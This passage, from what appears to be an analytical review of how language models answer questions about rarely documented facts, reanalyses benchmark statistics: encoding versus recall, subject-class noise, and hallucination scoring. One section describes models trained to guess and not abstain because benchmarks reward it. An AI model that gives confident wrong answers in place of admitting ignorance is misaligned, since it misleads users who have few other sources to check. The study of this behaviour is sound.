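| Academia | 15.8% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| General (from Wikipedia) | 47.6% | 36.5% | 27.3% |
| All | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |

An "unsure" answer lowers accuracy as much as a wrong one, so the table does not show whether rare material also leads to more confident errors.

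GPT-4 did worse on questions about the most popular academic entities (the head) than on questions about the least popular general ones (the tail). The academic questions were about scholars, papers, journals and conferences, such as where a particular researcher had received a PhD. A model could know a great deal of chemistry and still fail all of them, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 knew little about academic subjects.

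"Head" is also relative to the type of entity. Sun and colleagues ranked each type separately, and their head contains 767 film titles but about 1.8 million academic articles, most of them obscure. Similarly, if an evaluator ranked material within each subject class, the best-known entities in a sparse class might be rarer than ordinary ones in a well-documented class.

Sun and colleagues found no consistent pattern for relations. GPT-4 scored 42.9% on questions about common relations and 36.8% on questions about rare ones, whereas ChatGPT scored 18.6% and 22.3%. They suggest that a relation's name usually makes its meaning clear, so a model can understand it without having seen it often. However, 13 of the 16 models scored higher on the common relations, though never by much more than six points. The comparison is also weak because the common group had only 522 questions, which cover about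 22 relations at roughly 23 questions each. Rare relations may be slightly harder, but looking for them seems a poor way to find failures.

### Encoded but not recalled

Early studies mostly assumed that models get rare facts wrong because they have seen too few documents to learn them. Calderon and colleagues consider another possibility, that the model has stored the fact but does not produce it when asked. They created the WikiProfile benchmark to distinguish the two cases.

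They sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from the opening paragraphs and write questions about them. If any question about a fact turned out to be ambiguous, they discarded the fact. This left 2,150 facts with ten questions each:

- Two questions test whether the model has *encoded* the fact. Both supply the text that leads up to it on Wikipedia. One asks the model to complete the sentence, and the other asks a direct question.
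- Four questions test whether the model *knows* the fact, without supplying the text. Two ask for the entity that comes later in the original passage, and two are *reverse questions*, which ask for the entity that comes first.
- Four multiple-choice questions test whether the model can recognise the answer.

According to one passage, three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The bassist's name is the answer to the direct questions. The reverse questions include Paterson's name, and the answer is the band.

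The researchers put every question to each model eight times. If c answers were correct and i were incorrect, the grade for question q was

g(q) = c / (c + i)

A model has encoded a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for *at least one* of the two encoding questions, and it knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for *all four* knowledge questions. The researchers tested knowledge both with and without *thinking* (intermediate reasoning generated before the answer). They tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not get credit for working out a fact it had not stored.

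The paper tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25–33% of all the facts (26–34% elsewhere in the paper). With thinking, they failed to recall 11–12%.

Increasing model size mainly helped with encoding facts. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As size increased, a growing share of errors came from facts the model had encoded but could not recall.

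The results for rare material are clearest when one compares facts from the most-read and least-read fifths of the pages. These are the figures for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Most-read pages | Least-read pages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 |
| Of those, known without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 |
| Of those, known once thinking is allowed | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Several other leading models had a gap of more than 25 points in recall without thinking. Multiplying the first and last rows gives the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded and could recall with thinking, which is about 95% for the most-read pages and 79% for the least-read. So the second premise still holds for a strong recent model, at least for facts from little-read pages.

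### How much of the older view survives

Some of the contrast between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because passing at least one question out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing any question about a popular fact and a 90% chance for a rare one, and that the chances are independent. It would encode 99.75% of the popular facts and 99% of the rare ones, but would know only 81% and 66%. The same five-point difference would appear as a gap of less than one point in encoding and about 16 points in recall.

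Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the actual distortion is probably smaller. Still, the figures of 5 and 21 points do not show that recall accounts for four fifths of the problem with rare facts.

Calderon and colleagues have better evidence for their view. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts the model had encoded but not recalled, and at most about 20% of those it had not encoded. The questions need no chain of reasoning, so the models were probably not deducing most of the answers. Thinking also made their answers more consistent, which would not happen if it only produced a wider range of guesses.

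Results on reverse questions support the same conclusion. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could apparently recognise answers they had failed to produce.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found a similar effect by a different method. They supplied the first token of the correct answer, often just a few letters, and let the model continue. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one token. A random first token lowered accuracy.

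The first token reveals part of the answer, so some of these corrections may be informed guesses. To test this, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that suited the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned the same probability. The models were more confident in their continuations from the correct tokens. However, Sok and colleagues did not sort the questions by rarity, so their results support the idea of recall failures in general but provide little evidence of how many tail errors are recall failures.

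Strict grading can also understate a model's knowledge. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before *fine-tuning* (further training) and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer had the wrong format or was too wordy to match the answer key. Kandpal and colleagues graded by exact match, so their accuracy figures may be somewhat too low. Calderon and colleagues used a model to grade answers, which largely avoids the problem.

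The older view is probably still right about facts much rarer than those in WikiProfile. Calderon and colleagues wanted facts that even small models had a chance of encoding, and Wikipedia is a standard source of training data. They took the facts from opening paragraphs, where editors put the most important information. Even the least-read pages cover subjects that someone thought deserved an encyclopedia article. Many facts in a sparse subject class appear only in specialist journals, local records or out-of-print books, and there is no reason to assume that models have encoded 95% of those.

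Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that the total number of parameters in these models predicted factual knowledge better than the number used per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). The paper concludes that developers can fit more problem-solving skill into a model of a given size, but not more facts. If that is right, size still limits how many obscure facts a model can hold.

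*Beyond Questions* also suggests that models' answers leave out a lot, whatever the cause. GPT-5.4 covered 24% of the reference statements about the least popular entities, 29% about the middle group and 39% about the most popular. In each group, between 75% and 79% of its own statements were correct. The effect of popularity differed between the three models tested.

The cause of the errors affects how evaluators should ask questions. A test run with thinking switched off will count many recall failures that users of a thinking model would never see. Quoting a passage from the source may instead hide recall failures, since the extra context can prompt the model to produce a fact that it would not recall from an ordinary question. Evaluators who compare sparse and well-documented classes should therefore keep the thinking setting, the amount of context and the direction of the questions the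 same for both.

### Remembering one account of a disputed fact

Each question in the tests so far has one correct answer, though it may be worded in different ways. But sources can disagree about a fact, and one version may be much rarer than another. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a benchmark that tests whether models recall both versions.

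The researchers started with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. A model labelled each page with a detailed topic from the subject list of SuperGPQA, an existing benchmark, and looked for pages that gave incompatible accounts of the same fact. Comparing only pages with the same label eliminated at least 93.4% of the possible pairs, although they also compared pages with different labels if they mentioned the same entity or event. The subject list helped to find material for questions but did not spread the questions evenly across subjects, as 39.4% of them are about news and public information.

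GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions. Another model searched the web for independent support for each account, and human reviewers made the final selection of 1,094 questions. The prompt told the models being tested to give every value they could recall if reputable sources disagreed. Here are five of the 32 results:

| Model | All accounts | Only some | None, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
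| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The order of the top three may be due to chance. The 1,094 questions come from only 402 disagreements, because the researchers often asked about the same disagreement in more than one way. If each disagreement counts as one independent question, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

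Larger models did much better, and thinking raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for complete answers by 14 points. The newest models tested, such as Tencent's Hy3, came out in July 2026. More capable models have appeared since, but no published test of rare facts seems to include them.

Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a public collection supported each account. More documents for the more common account were associated with fewer complete failures, but mostly with answers that gave only one account. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the count for the rarer account was associated with a 15-point rise in complete answers. These are only correlations, and the public collection may differ from the data any particular model was trained on.

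The three leading models gave at least one documented account for more than 97% of the questions, and many of the questions are about very famous people, so the best score of 52.4% does not measure accuracy on obscure facts. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Models that gave both dates typically explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th. A model that gave only the 26th would be right about her birth but would still receive only partial credit.

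The benchmark shows that a model can answer a question about a well-known person and still leave out a rarer account that it should mention. Sampling by subject would not help much to find such omissions, because both dates for Mother Teresa's birth belong to the same subject class.

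## Differences in accuracy between subject classes

If the third premise holds and subject classes separate rare material from common material, models should score lower in thinly documented classes than in well-documented ones. Several benchmarks report accuracy by class, and many of the gaps look wide. But most classes contain few questions, so chance can produce wide gaps even when a model is equally good at every subject.

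### Three problems from each branch of mathematics

*MSC-180* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contains three theorems, drawn from undergraduate and graduate textbooks, for each of 60 of the 63 top-level classes in the mathematics scheme. The other three classes cover general works, history and mathematics education, which offer little to prove. The researchers stated each theorem in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and tested three *provers*, models that write such proofs. Two provers had 32 attempts at each theorem. The third, which searches for a proof step by step, had a search budget meant to be comparable.

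The best prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 34 of the 180 problems, or 18.9%. It solved at least one problem in 25 of the 60 branches. To measure how much the pass rate varied between branches, the researchers used the coefficient of variation:

CV = σ / μ

Here μ is the average of the branches' pass rates and σ is their standard deviation. The result was 1.27 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and higher for the other two. Li and colleagues describe these values as four to six times the threshold for high variability, which implies a threshold of about 0.3. They conclude that the provers still rely on patterns from their training data and lack reasoning skills that carry over between branches.

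That conclusion needs a comparison with chance. A branch with three problems can only have a pass rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the rates will differ a great deal whatever the prover's abilities are. Suppose the prover had the same probability p of solving a problem in every branch. The standard deviation of the branch pass rates would then be √(p(1 − p)/3), and the coefficient would be

CV = √( (1 − p) / (3p) )

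With p = 0.189, this comes to 1.20. The expected number of branches with at least one success would be 60 × (1 − 0.811³), or about 28. A prover equally strong in every branch would therefore produce nearly the results the researchers observed.

The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because 34 successes in exactly 25 branches would give a coefficient of at least 1.30. Even so, chance alone would produce a value of 1.30 or more about one time in seven.

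These results don't show that the prover was equally good at every branch. The best estimate of the true standard deviation between branches is about 12 percentage points, which is large compared with the average accuracy of 19%, but three problems per branch are too few to rule out zero. Even if the prover were equally good at every branch, the coefficient would fall to 0.3 only with about 48 problems per branch, or 2,880 in total.

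| Prover | Solved, of 180 | Reported CV | CV expected from chance alone | Core branches | Interdisciplinary branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 34 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Kimina-Prover | 30 | 1.43 | 1.29 | 11.1% | 29.6% |
| BFS-Prover | 8 | 1.72 | 2.68 | 2.4% | 9.3% |

The standard deviation of 0.077 that the paper reports for BFS-Prover is impossible. With eight successes, the standard deviation is lowest when each falls in a different branch, and even then it is 0.113. Even with correct values, the coefficient would be a poor way to compare these provers, because it rises as the pass rate falls, so a weak prover gets a high value even if it is equally weak in every branch.

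Larger groups of branches give clearer results. About 70% of the problems come from core mathematics, such as algebra, number theory and topology, and the rest come from interdisciplinary fields such as mathematical physics and biology. All three provers did worse on the core problems. A gap as wide as DeepSeek-Prover-V2's would arise by chance about one time in nine, but one as wide as Kimina-Prover's would arise less than one time in a hundred.

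The difference between these two groups is probably real, but it does not look like an effect of rarity, since number theory and algebra are not obscure subjects. Li and colleagues suggest that interdisciplinary problems more often come down to calculation, which the provers handle better than abstract argument. Pass rates also varied with the level of the problems, reaching up to 40% on undergraduate problems and at most 20% on graduate ones, so a branch could look weak because its three problems happened to be advanced.

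All three provers were 2025 models with 7 billion parameters, and their scores are out of date because there are now stronger systems. The arithmetic still applies to any benchmark with three questions per class.

### Fifty questions in each of 285 subfields

Multiple-choice questions allow much larger classes. *SuperGPQA* (2025) has 26,529 graduate-level questions in 13 disciplines, 72 fields and 285 subfields, with at least 50 in each subfield. It was designed to cover subjects that earlier benchmarks neglected, such as agriculture and light industry. The best model tested, DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.8% overall.

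The totals for the disciplines are very unequal. Science, engineering and medicine together account for 77.2% of the questions.

| Discipline | Questions | Share that require calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 9,838 | 66.3% |
| Engineering | 7,892 | 55.4% |
| Medicine | 2,755 | 3.3% |
| Economics | 873 | 20.5% |
| Law | 656 | 0.5% |
| Agriculture | 485 | 1.4% |
| Military science | 205 | 3.4% |
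| Sociology | 143 | 2.1% |

The benchmark's makers used a similar number of reference books for each subfield, but some classes ended up with fewer usable questions than others. They attribute this imbalance to how they collected and checked the questions. Sociology has so few questions that a model that got them all wrong instead of 60% of them right would lose only about 0.3 points overall.

Accuracy in one discipline is also hard to compare with accuracy in another. Two thirds of the science questions require calculation and almost none of the law questions do, so a difference in accuracy between science and law would partly reflect the difference between calculating and remembering. The makers also used models' answers to identify questions that were too easy. If they removed more questions from the subjects that models knew best, the remaining questions would understate the differences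 between subjects.

The class size causes a separate problem. Suppose a model's true accuracy were 60% in every one of the 285 subfields, and each had exactly 50 questions. The standard error in each subfield would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

Most subfields would score between about 46% and 74%. Among all 285, the worst would be expected to score about 40% and the best about 79%, and about 16 would score below 50%. A reader could easily find an explanation for each of the worst subfields, but these explanations would all be wrong because the low scores would be due to chance.

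An evaluator has to compare the lowest score with what chance would produce across all 285 subfields. Chance alone would produce a score of 34% or lower in at least one subfield only about one time in twenty, so a score that low would be good evidence of a real weakness. A score of 42% would be no evidence of weakness if the evaluator had chosen that subfield because it was among the worst.

### Gaps between medical specialties

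A hospital might want to know how reliable a model is in one specialty before using it there. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 cases in 38 specialties, collected from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese. A grading model checks each response against a list of criteria that another model derived from a physician's answer. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models tested, at 39.2%.

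Models generally did better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in dentistry, paediatric surgery, and allergy and immunology. Yan and colleagues suggest that training data contain less about niche fields. The class sizes make this difficult to establish. Gastroenterology and hepatology have 375 cases, urology has 210 and psychiatry has 205, which leaves 1,966 for the other 35 specialties, an average of 56 each. For a specialty with 56 cases and an average score of 39%, the standard error could be as high as 6.5 percentage points.

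Many models are weak in the same specialties, but this may be because they all answered the same cases. If the cases in paediatric surgery happened to be unusually hard, every model would do badly on them. Testing another 38 models would not show how any of them would do on other cases in paediatric surgery.

Yan and colleagues also found that scores in pathology and radiation oncology correlated less with scores in the rest of medicine, and inferred that these fields require distinct knowledge. That may be right, but random error also lowers correlations. Scores in a specialty with few cases would correlate less with other scores even if they depended on the same abilities.

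Missing knowledge does not seem to explain most of the failures in this benchmark. When GPT-4.1 classified the errors in the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of six models, it found knowledge gaps in 0% to 17% of the cases and failures to account for the patient's particular circumstances in 35% to 48%. On cases from January 2026, access to medical sources raised GPT-5.2's score only from 36.8% to 37.2%. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, gained more, from 8.7% to 15.5%.

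In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested rare material more directly. They started with published case reports, in which doctors describe unusual patients, and kept recent ones that few other articles had cited. Each question describes a patient whom the standard guidelines do not cover and asks what to do next. Eight physicians reviewed the questions, and 639 passed. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the nine models, at 56.0%.

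Some of the 11 specialties had very few questions. The table shows eight of the 11, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published figures.

| Specialty | Case reports in the full collection | Questions | GPT-5.2 accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 15,606 | 284 | 56.7% | 51–62% |
| Surgery | 13,216 | 169 | 53.3% | 46–61% |
| Basic sciences | 4,571 | 25 | 72.0% | 52–86% |
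| Neurology | 1,872 | 17 | 23.5% | 10–47% |
| Dentistry | 1,678 | 14 | 57.1% | 33–79% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 1,654 | 11 | 72.7% | 43–90% |
| Paediatrics | 1,642 | 14 | 57.1% | 33–79% |
| Oncology | 1,078 | 12 | 58.3% | 32–81% |

GPT-5.2's low score in neurology comes from answering 4 of 17 questions correctly. If its true accuracy were 56%, it would do that badly on 17 questions only 0.7% of the time. But neurology is the lowest of 11 specialties, and the chance that at least one of the 11 would look that bad is about 7%. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large among the 11 specialties about one time in five. The other eight models also scored lower in neurology than overall, but they answered the same 17 questions. Neurology may well be a real weakness, and another hundred questions would probably show whether it is.

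The number of case reports in a specialty does not predict GPT-5.2's accuracy. It answered 61% of questions correctly (31 of 51) in the four specialties with the fewest reports (oncology, paediatrics, obstetrics and gynaecology, and dentistry), and 55% in the two with the most. The count is only a rough guide to how well documented a specialty is, and 51 questions is a small sample. Lee and colleagues also chose unusual cases in every specialty, so the cases may be equally rare in sparsely and well-documented specialties.

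That may also explain why searching helped much more here than in LiveMedBench. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 56% to 82% with five retrieved case reports. The collection it searched included the reports that the researchers had used to write the questions, which is a big advantage. Still, the result suggests that the model often lacked a particular fact about a rare case, in large specialties as well as small ones.

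### An older test with larger classes

Differences between subject schemes are much easier to establish when each has hundreds or thousands of questions. *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* tested whether 18 models, the newest from 2024, could tell if one category belongs under another in ten schemes. In the harder version of the test, half the questions give the correct parent category and half give one of that parent's siblings. Random guessing would score 50%, although models could also answer "I don't know".

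| Scheme | What it covers | Questions | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | Products | 606 | 92.1% |
| ICD-10-CM | Diseases | 1,462 | 91.7% |
| OAE | Adverse medical events | 2,580 | 82.2% |
| ACM CCS | Computer science | 1,525 | 70.8% |
| NCBI | Organisms | 3,696 | 65.3% |
| GeoNames | Geographical concepts | 492 | 65.2% |
| Glottolog | Languages | 2,980 | 62.6% |

The 21-point gap between the disease and computing schemes is far too large to be chance. GPT-4 is an old model, and its scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern is still informative. The researchers estimated each scheme's popularity from the number of Google results for 100 of its category names. Accuracy tended to be lower for less popular schemes, as one would expect if rarity reduced accuracy.

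The two medical schemes are exceptions. The researchers suggest that models have seen many disease codes because American insurers use them for billing. In the scheme of adverse events, a category's name often resembles its parent's, so a model can guess the answer from the words. A specialised subject can therefore be easy because there are more documents about it than its popularity suggests, or because its questions contain clues.

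Within most schemes, including those for computing and diseases, accuracy tended to fall from the root of the tree towards the leaves, where the categories are most specific. The scheme of organisms was an exception, because accuracy rose sharply at the last level. A species name usually contains the name of its genus, so a model can place *Verbascum chaixii* under *Verbascum* without knowing any botany.

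Because accuracy falls towards the most specific categories, the level of the scheme used for sampling matters. If a broad class contains both easy general categories and difficult specific ones, its average accuracy will hide much of the difference between them. But the test measured only knowledge of the schemes themselves.

### Separating real gaps from noise

Evaluators can reduce the problem of noise in several ways, starting with a minimum class size. To estimate accuracy to within d on either side, with 95% confidence, a class needs about

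n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

questions. For a true accuracy of 60%, that is 92 questions for a margin of 10 points and 369 for a margin of 5. If the makers of *SuperGPQA* had spread their 26,529 questions evenly, each subfield would have had 93. Even a benchmark of that size could therefore give only a rough estimate for each of its 285 subfields.

Class scores should be reported with confidence intervals, but the usual formula does not work for very small classes. In each of 35 branches of mathematics, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved none of the three problems. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for those branches, as if the result were certain, whereas an exact 95% interval runs from 0% to 71%.

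Another approach is *partial pooling*, which combines a class's own score with the average over all classes. In its simplest form, the estimate for a class is

w × (class score) + (1 − w) × (overall average), with w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the true standard deviation between classes and SE is the standard error of the class score. When a class has fewer questions, its estimate depends more on the other classes. For example, if the average is 60%, τ is 5 points and one class scores 40% on 50 questions, the weight on that class's own score, w, is about 0.34 and its estimate is 53%. With 300 questions, w is about 0.76 and the estimate is 45%.

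Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, apply a more elaborate version to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. They analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects, which had between 91 and 1,534 questions each. Their method gives each model a general ability and a separate ability for each subject, and penalises differences between the two. The strength of the penalty determines how much the subjects borrow from one another. Up to a constant factor, the error in a subject's ability scores is no greater than the smaller of

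√(1 / min(N, J)) + h  and  √(1 / min(N, Jₜ))

N is the number of models, J is the total number of questions, Jₜ is the number of questions in the subject, and h measures how far the most unusual subject departs from general ability. The first expression applies when all subjects share one set of ability scores, and the second applies when each subject is treated separately. Borrowing information from other subjects helps most when the subjects are similar and each has few questions.

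In simulations with 18 subjects of 50 to 100 questions each, partial pooling gave much better estimates than treating each subject separately. When the subjects differed more, it also beat treating them all as one.

In most MMLU subjects, the models ranked in nearly the same order as they did overall. College mathematics was the clearest exception, with a rank correlation of 0.44. Abstract algebra, high-school physics and high-school mathematics also departed from the overall order, as did two non-quantitative subjects, "global facts" and "moral scenarios". Less familiar subjects such as prehistory and virology had correlations above 0.98. Whether a subject involved mathematics seems to have mattered more than how obscure it was.

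This evidence is limited because about 98% of the models were community-made variants of a fairly small set of base models, and half of those with a recorded size had about 7 billion parameters. The analysis also covers only how the models rank. If every model did badly on virology, their ranking could stay the same, and the analysis would not show that the subject was unusual.

Partial pooling can make rare failures harder to find because it may hide real weaknesses in sparse classes. These classes often have the fewest questions, so pooling moves their scores furthest towards the average. Using the more elaborate method, Xie and colleagues found that 19.6% of the questions provided no information about ability. Models answered an average of 17.1% of these correctly, compared with 64.5% of the others. Some may have wrong answer keys, but others may concern rare facts that even good models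 miss. An evaluator should also report the unpooled scores and have someone read the questions that the method ignores.

The most convincing check is to test the worst classes again with fresh questions. In the example with 285 equally easy subfields, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 48% in the first test and about 60% in the second. If true accuracy varied between subfields with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest tenth would average about 45% in the first test and 55% in the second. Fifty fresh questions for each of the 28 subfields in the lowest tenth (1,400 in total) would easily distinguish these two cases. Confirming a weakness in any one subfield would take more, perhaps 300 questions.

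Different people should write the second set. If the original writer tended to write difficult questions or misunderstood part of the subject, new questions from the same person would probably give the same low score.

### Between classes or within them

Even a gap that remains after these checks may have little to do with how rare the facts are. The clearest differences so far are between mathematics and other subjects, or between types of question. That leaves the question of how large a gap an evaluator should expect between two classes that differ only in their share of rare facts.

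Gemini 3 Pro recalls about 95% of facts from the most-read Wikipedia pages and 79% from the least-read, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy could differ between classes. If every class is a mixture of these two kinds of fact, the gap between two classes is 16 percentage points multiplied by the difference in their shares of facts from the least-read pages. The last column gives the number of questions per class needed for an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% significance level.

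| Rare facts in the sparse class | Rare facts in the well-documented class | Accuracy in each | Gap | Questions needed per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 79.0% and 95.0% | 16 points | 65 |
| 80% | 20% | 82.2% and 91.8% | 9.6 points | 190 |
| 60% | 40% | 85.4% and 88.6% | 3.2 points | 1,730 |

Fairly small samples are enough to detect the gap in accuracy between classes that separate rare facts from common ones almost perfectly. If the classes separate them only slightly, the gap is too small to detect with any practical number of questions per class. The third and fifth premises depend on each other, since a scheme that sorts rare material poorly also needs far larger samples.

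No benchmark has measured these shares, but other results suggest that much of the tail lies within classes. Within the single subject of film, GPT-4 did far worse on obscure films than on popular ones. The off-guideline medical questions were hard in both the largest and smallest specialties. However, *Fact or Guesswork?* found that accuracy tended to be lower in medical categories with fewer PubMed results, so classes probably carry some information about rarity.

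Finer classes would probably separate rare material better, since a class for one family of mosses has fewer well-known facts than a class for all plants. But each class would also have fewer questions, and people agree less about which questions belong in finer classes.

For now, the third premise looks weak for broad classes and untested for fine ones. A direct test would use ten sparsely documented classes and ten well-documented ones, with 200 questions about common facts and 200 about rare facts in each, or 8,000 in total. If accuracy differed mainly between common and rare facts within each class, an evaluator would do better to search for rare facts in every class than to add classes.

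## Honesty on thinly documented subjects

When a model lacks the answer to a question, it can abstain or give a wrong answer. Both usually count as failures in accuracy figures, although a wrong answer is worse because the user may believe it. The difference matters most on thinly documented subjects, where models are more likely to lack the answer and users have few other sources to check.

In evaluations of this kind, *honesty* means admitting ignorance and not inventing facts or sources. The benchmarks below use hard questions and record how models respond when they cannot give the right answer. They do not test for lying, which means stating something one knows to be false. A test for lying would first have to establish that a model has learned the right answer and then show that it gives a different one, for example under pressure from a user.

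Even on this narrower definition, a wrong answer is not necessarily dishonest. A model that repeats an error from its training data has made an honest mistake. A model may also have stored the right fact and failed to recall it, as leading models often did in the WikiProfile tests. Evaluators usually cannot tell these mistakes from guesses, so they count both as *hallucinations*.

### Ignorance and guessing

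The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and *abstentions*, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is therefore

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Suppose a model has a hallucination rate of 60% in every subject and never gives partial answers.

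| | Well-documented class | Sparse class |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong | 6% | 42% |
| Abstained | 4% | 28% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 6% | 58% |

The model gives seven times as many wrong answers in the sparse class, but only because it has learned less about that subject. The higher count is therefore not evidence that the model is less honest there. It still matters to users, who would get more wrong answers than right ones.

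A higher hallucination rate would be evidence of that. If the rate in the sparse class were 80%, the model would answer 56% of the questions wrongly, 50 percentage points more than in the well-documented class. Ignorance would account for 36 of those points and extra guessing for the other 14. An evaluator who reports only the share of wrong answers cannot distinguish the two.

### Facts that appear once in the training data

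*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala et al., 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect wrong answers about rare facts. It builds on a result that Kalai and Vempala first presented in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The argument starts with an old problem in statistics. A naturalist has caught N butterflies and wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet caught. Alan Turing's estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by N. This works because a butterfly removed from the catch leaves no others of its species behind only if that species was caught once. The estimate is therefore the fraction of the N butterflies whose species would be new to a catch made up of all the others.

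The same method works for facts in training data. Suppose the data mention birthdays 100 times, eight times for each of ten famous people and once for each of 20 others. The *singleton rate* is 20/100, or 20%. In more text of the same kind, about 20% of the birthday mentions would concern people whose birthdays were not in the original data.

The argument that missing facts lead to wrong answers relies on two further assumptions. The first is that the facts are arbitrary, so a model cannot work them out from the rest of the data. Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense, whereas a model might deduce an unfamiliar sum or theorem. The second is that the model is *calibrated*, which here means roughly that it gives confident-looking statements the same total probability as they have in the training text. The first stage of training pushes models towards calibration. The resulting *base model* produces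 birthdays about as often as its training text does, including for people whose birthdays it has never seen, and nearly all the dates it gives for those people will be wrong.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. For birthdays, E is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the error rate must be at least 18%. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%. For true-or-false questions E is 1, so the formula gives a negative number and sets no minimum.

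In this result, the number of facts mentioned only once in the training data indicates how many other facts are missing from it altogether. This does not mean that models get the once-mentioned facts wrong. A model may well remember a birthday that it saw once.

The result also applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training text, so famous people count for more. An evaluator who draws equally from every subject class uses a different mix of questions. Counting singletons separately within each class would help, but a model that is calibrated overall may still be badly calibrated in a small class.

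*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, also points out that one of the bounds from the 2023 work guarantees nothing once the training corpus is too large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it. A further assumption about probabilities removes this limit.

The theorem's biggest restriction is that it covers only base models. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinations by saying "I don't know" to every other question. Companies train base models further, which can teach them to abstain. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect more ignorance in classes with more singletons, but it does not predict whether a finished model will guess or abstain.

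### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining guessing to how benchmarks score answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Guessing on such a benchmark can only raise a model's score, so developers who optimise for these scores may be training models to guess.

Their proposed remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

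p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% implies a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% implies a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of 1. Its 6,000 short questions, which a GPT-5 agent wrote from authoritative sources, cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers chose these domains, which together account for 44% of US wages, partly for their economic weight. Most of the topics are well documented, but many of the questions concern rare facts, such as which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

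Models answer without search tools. The instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but do not state the penalty. The score is

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct answers, partly correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. A model that abstained every time would score zero. That would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch, because only three scored above zero.

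Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, has kept testing new models. Its *AA-Omniscience* results page gave GPT-5.5 a score of 20, and the company later reported 43 for Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the remaining questions, with a score of 67. The table combines published figures with approximate values calculated from them.

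| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
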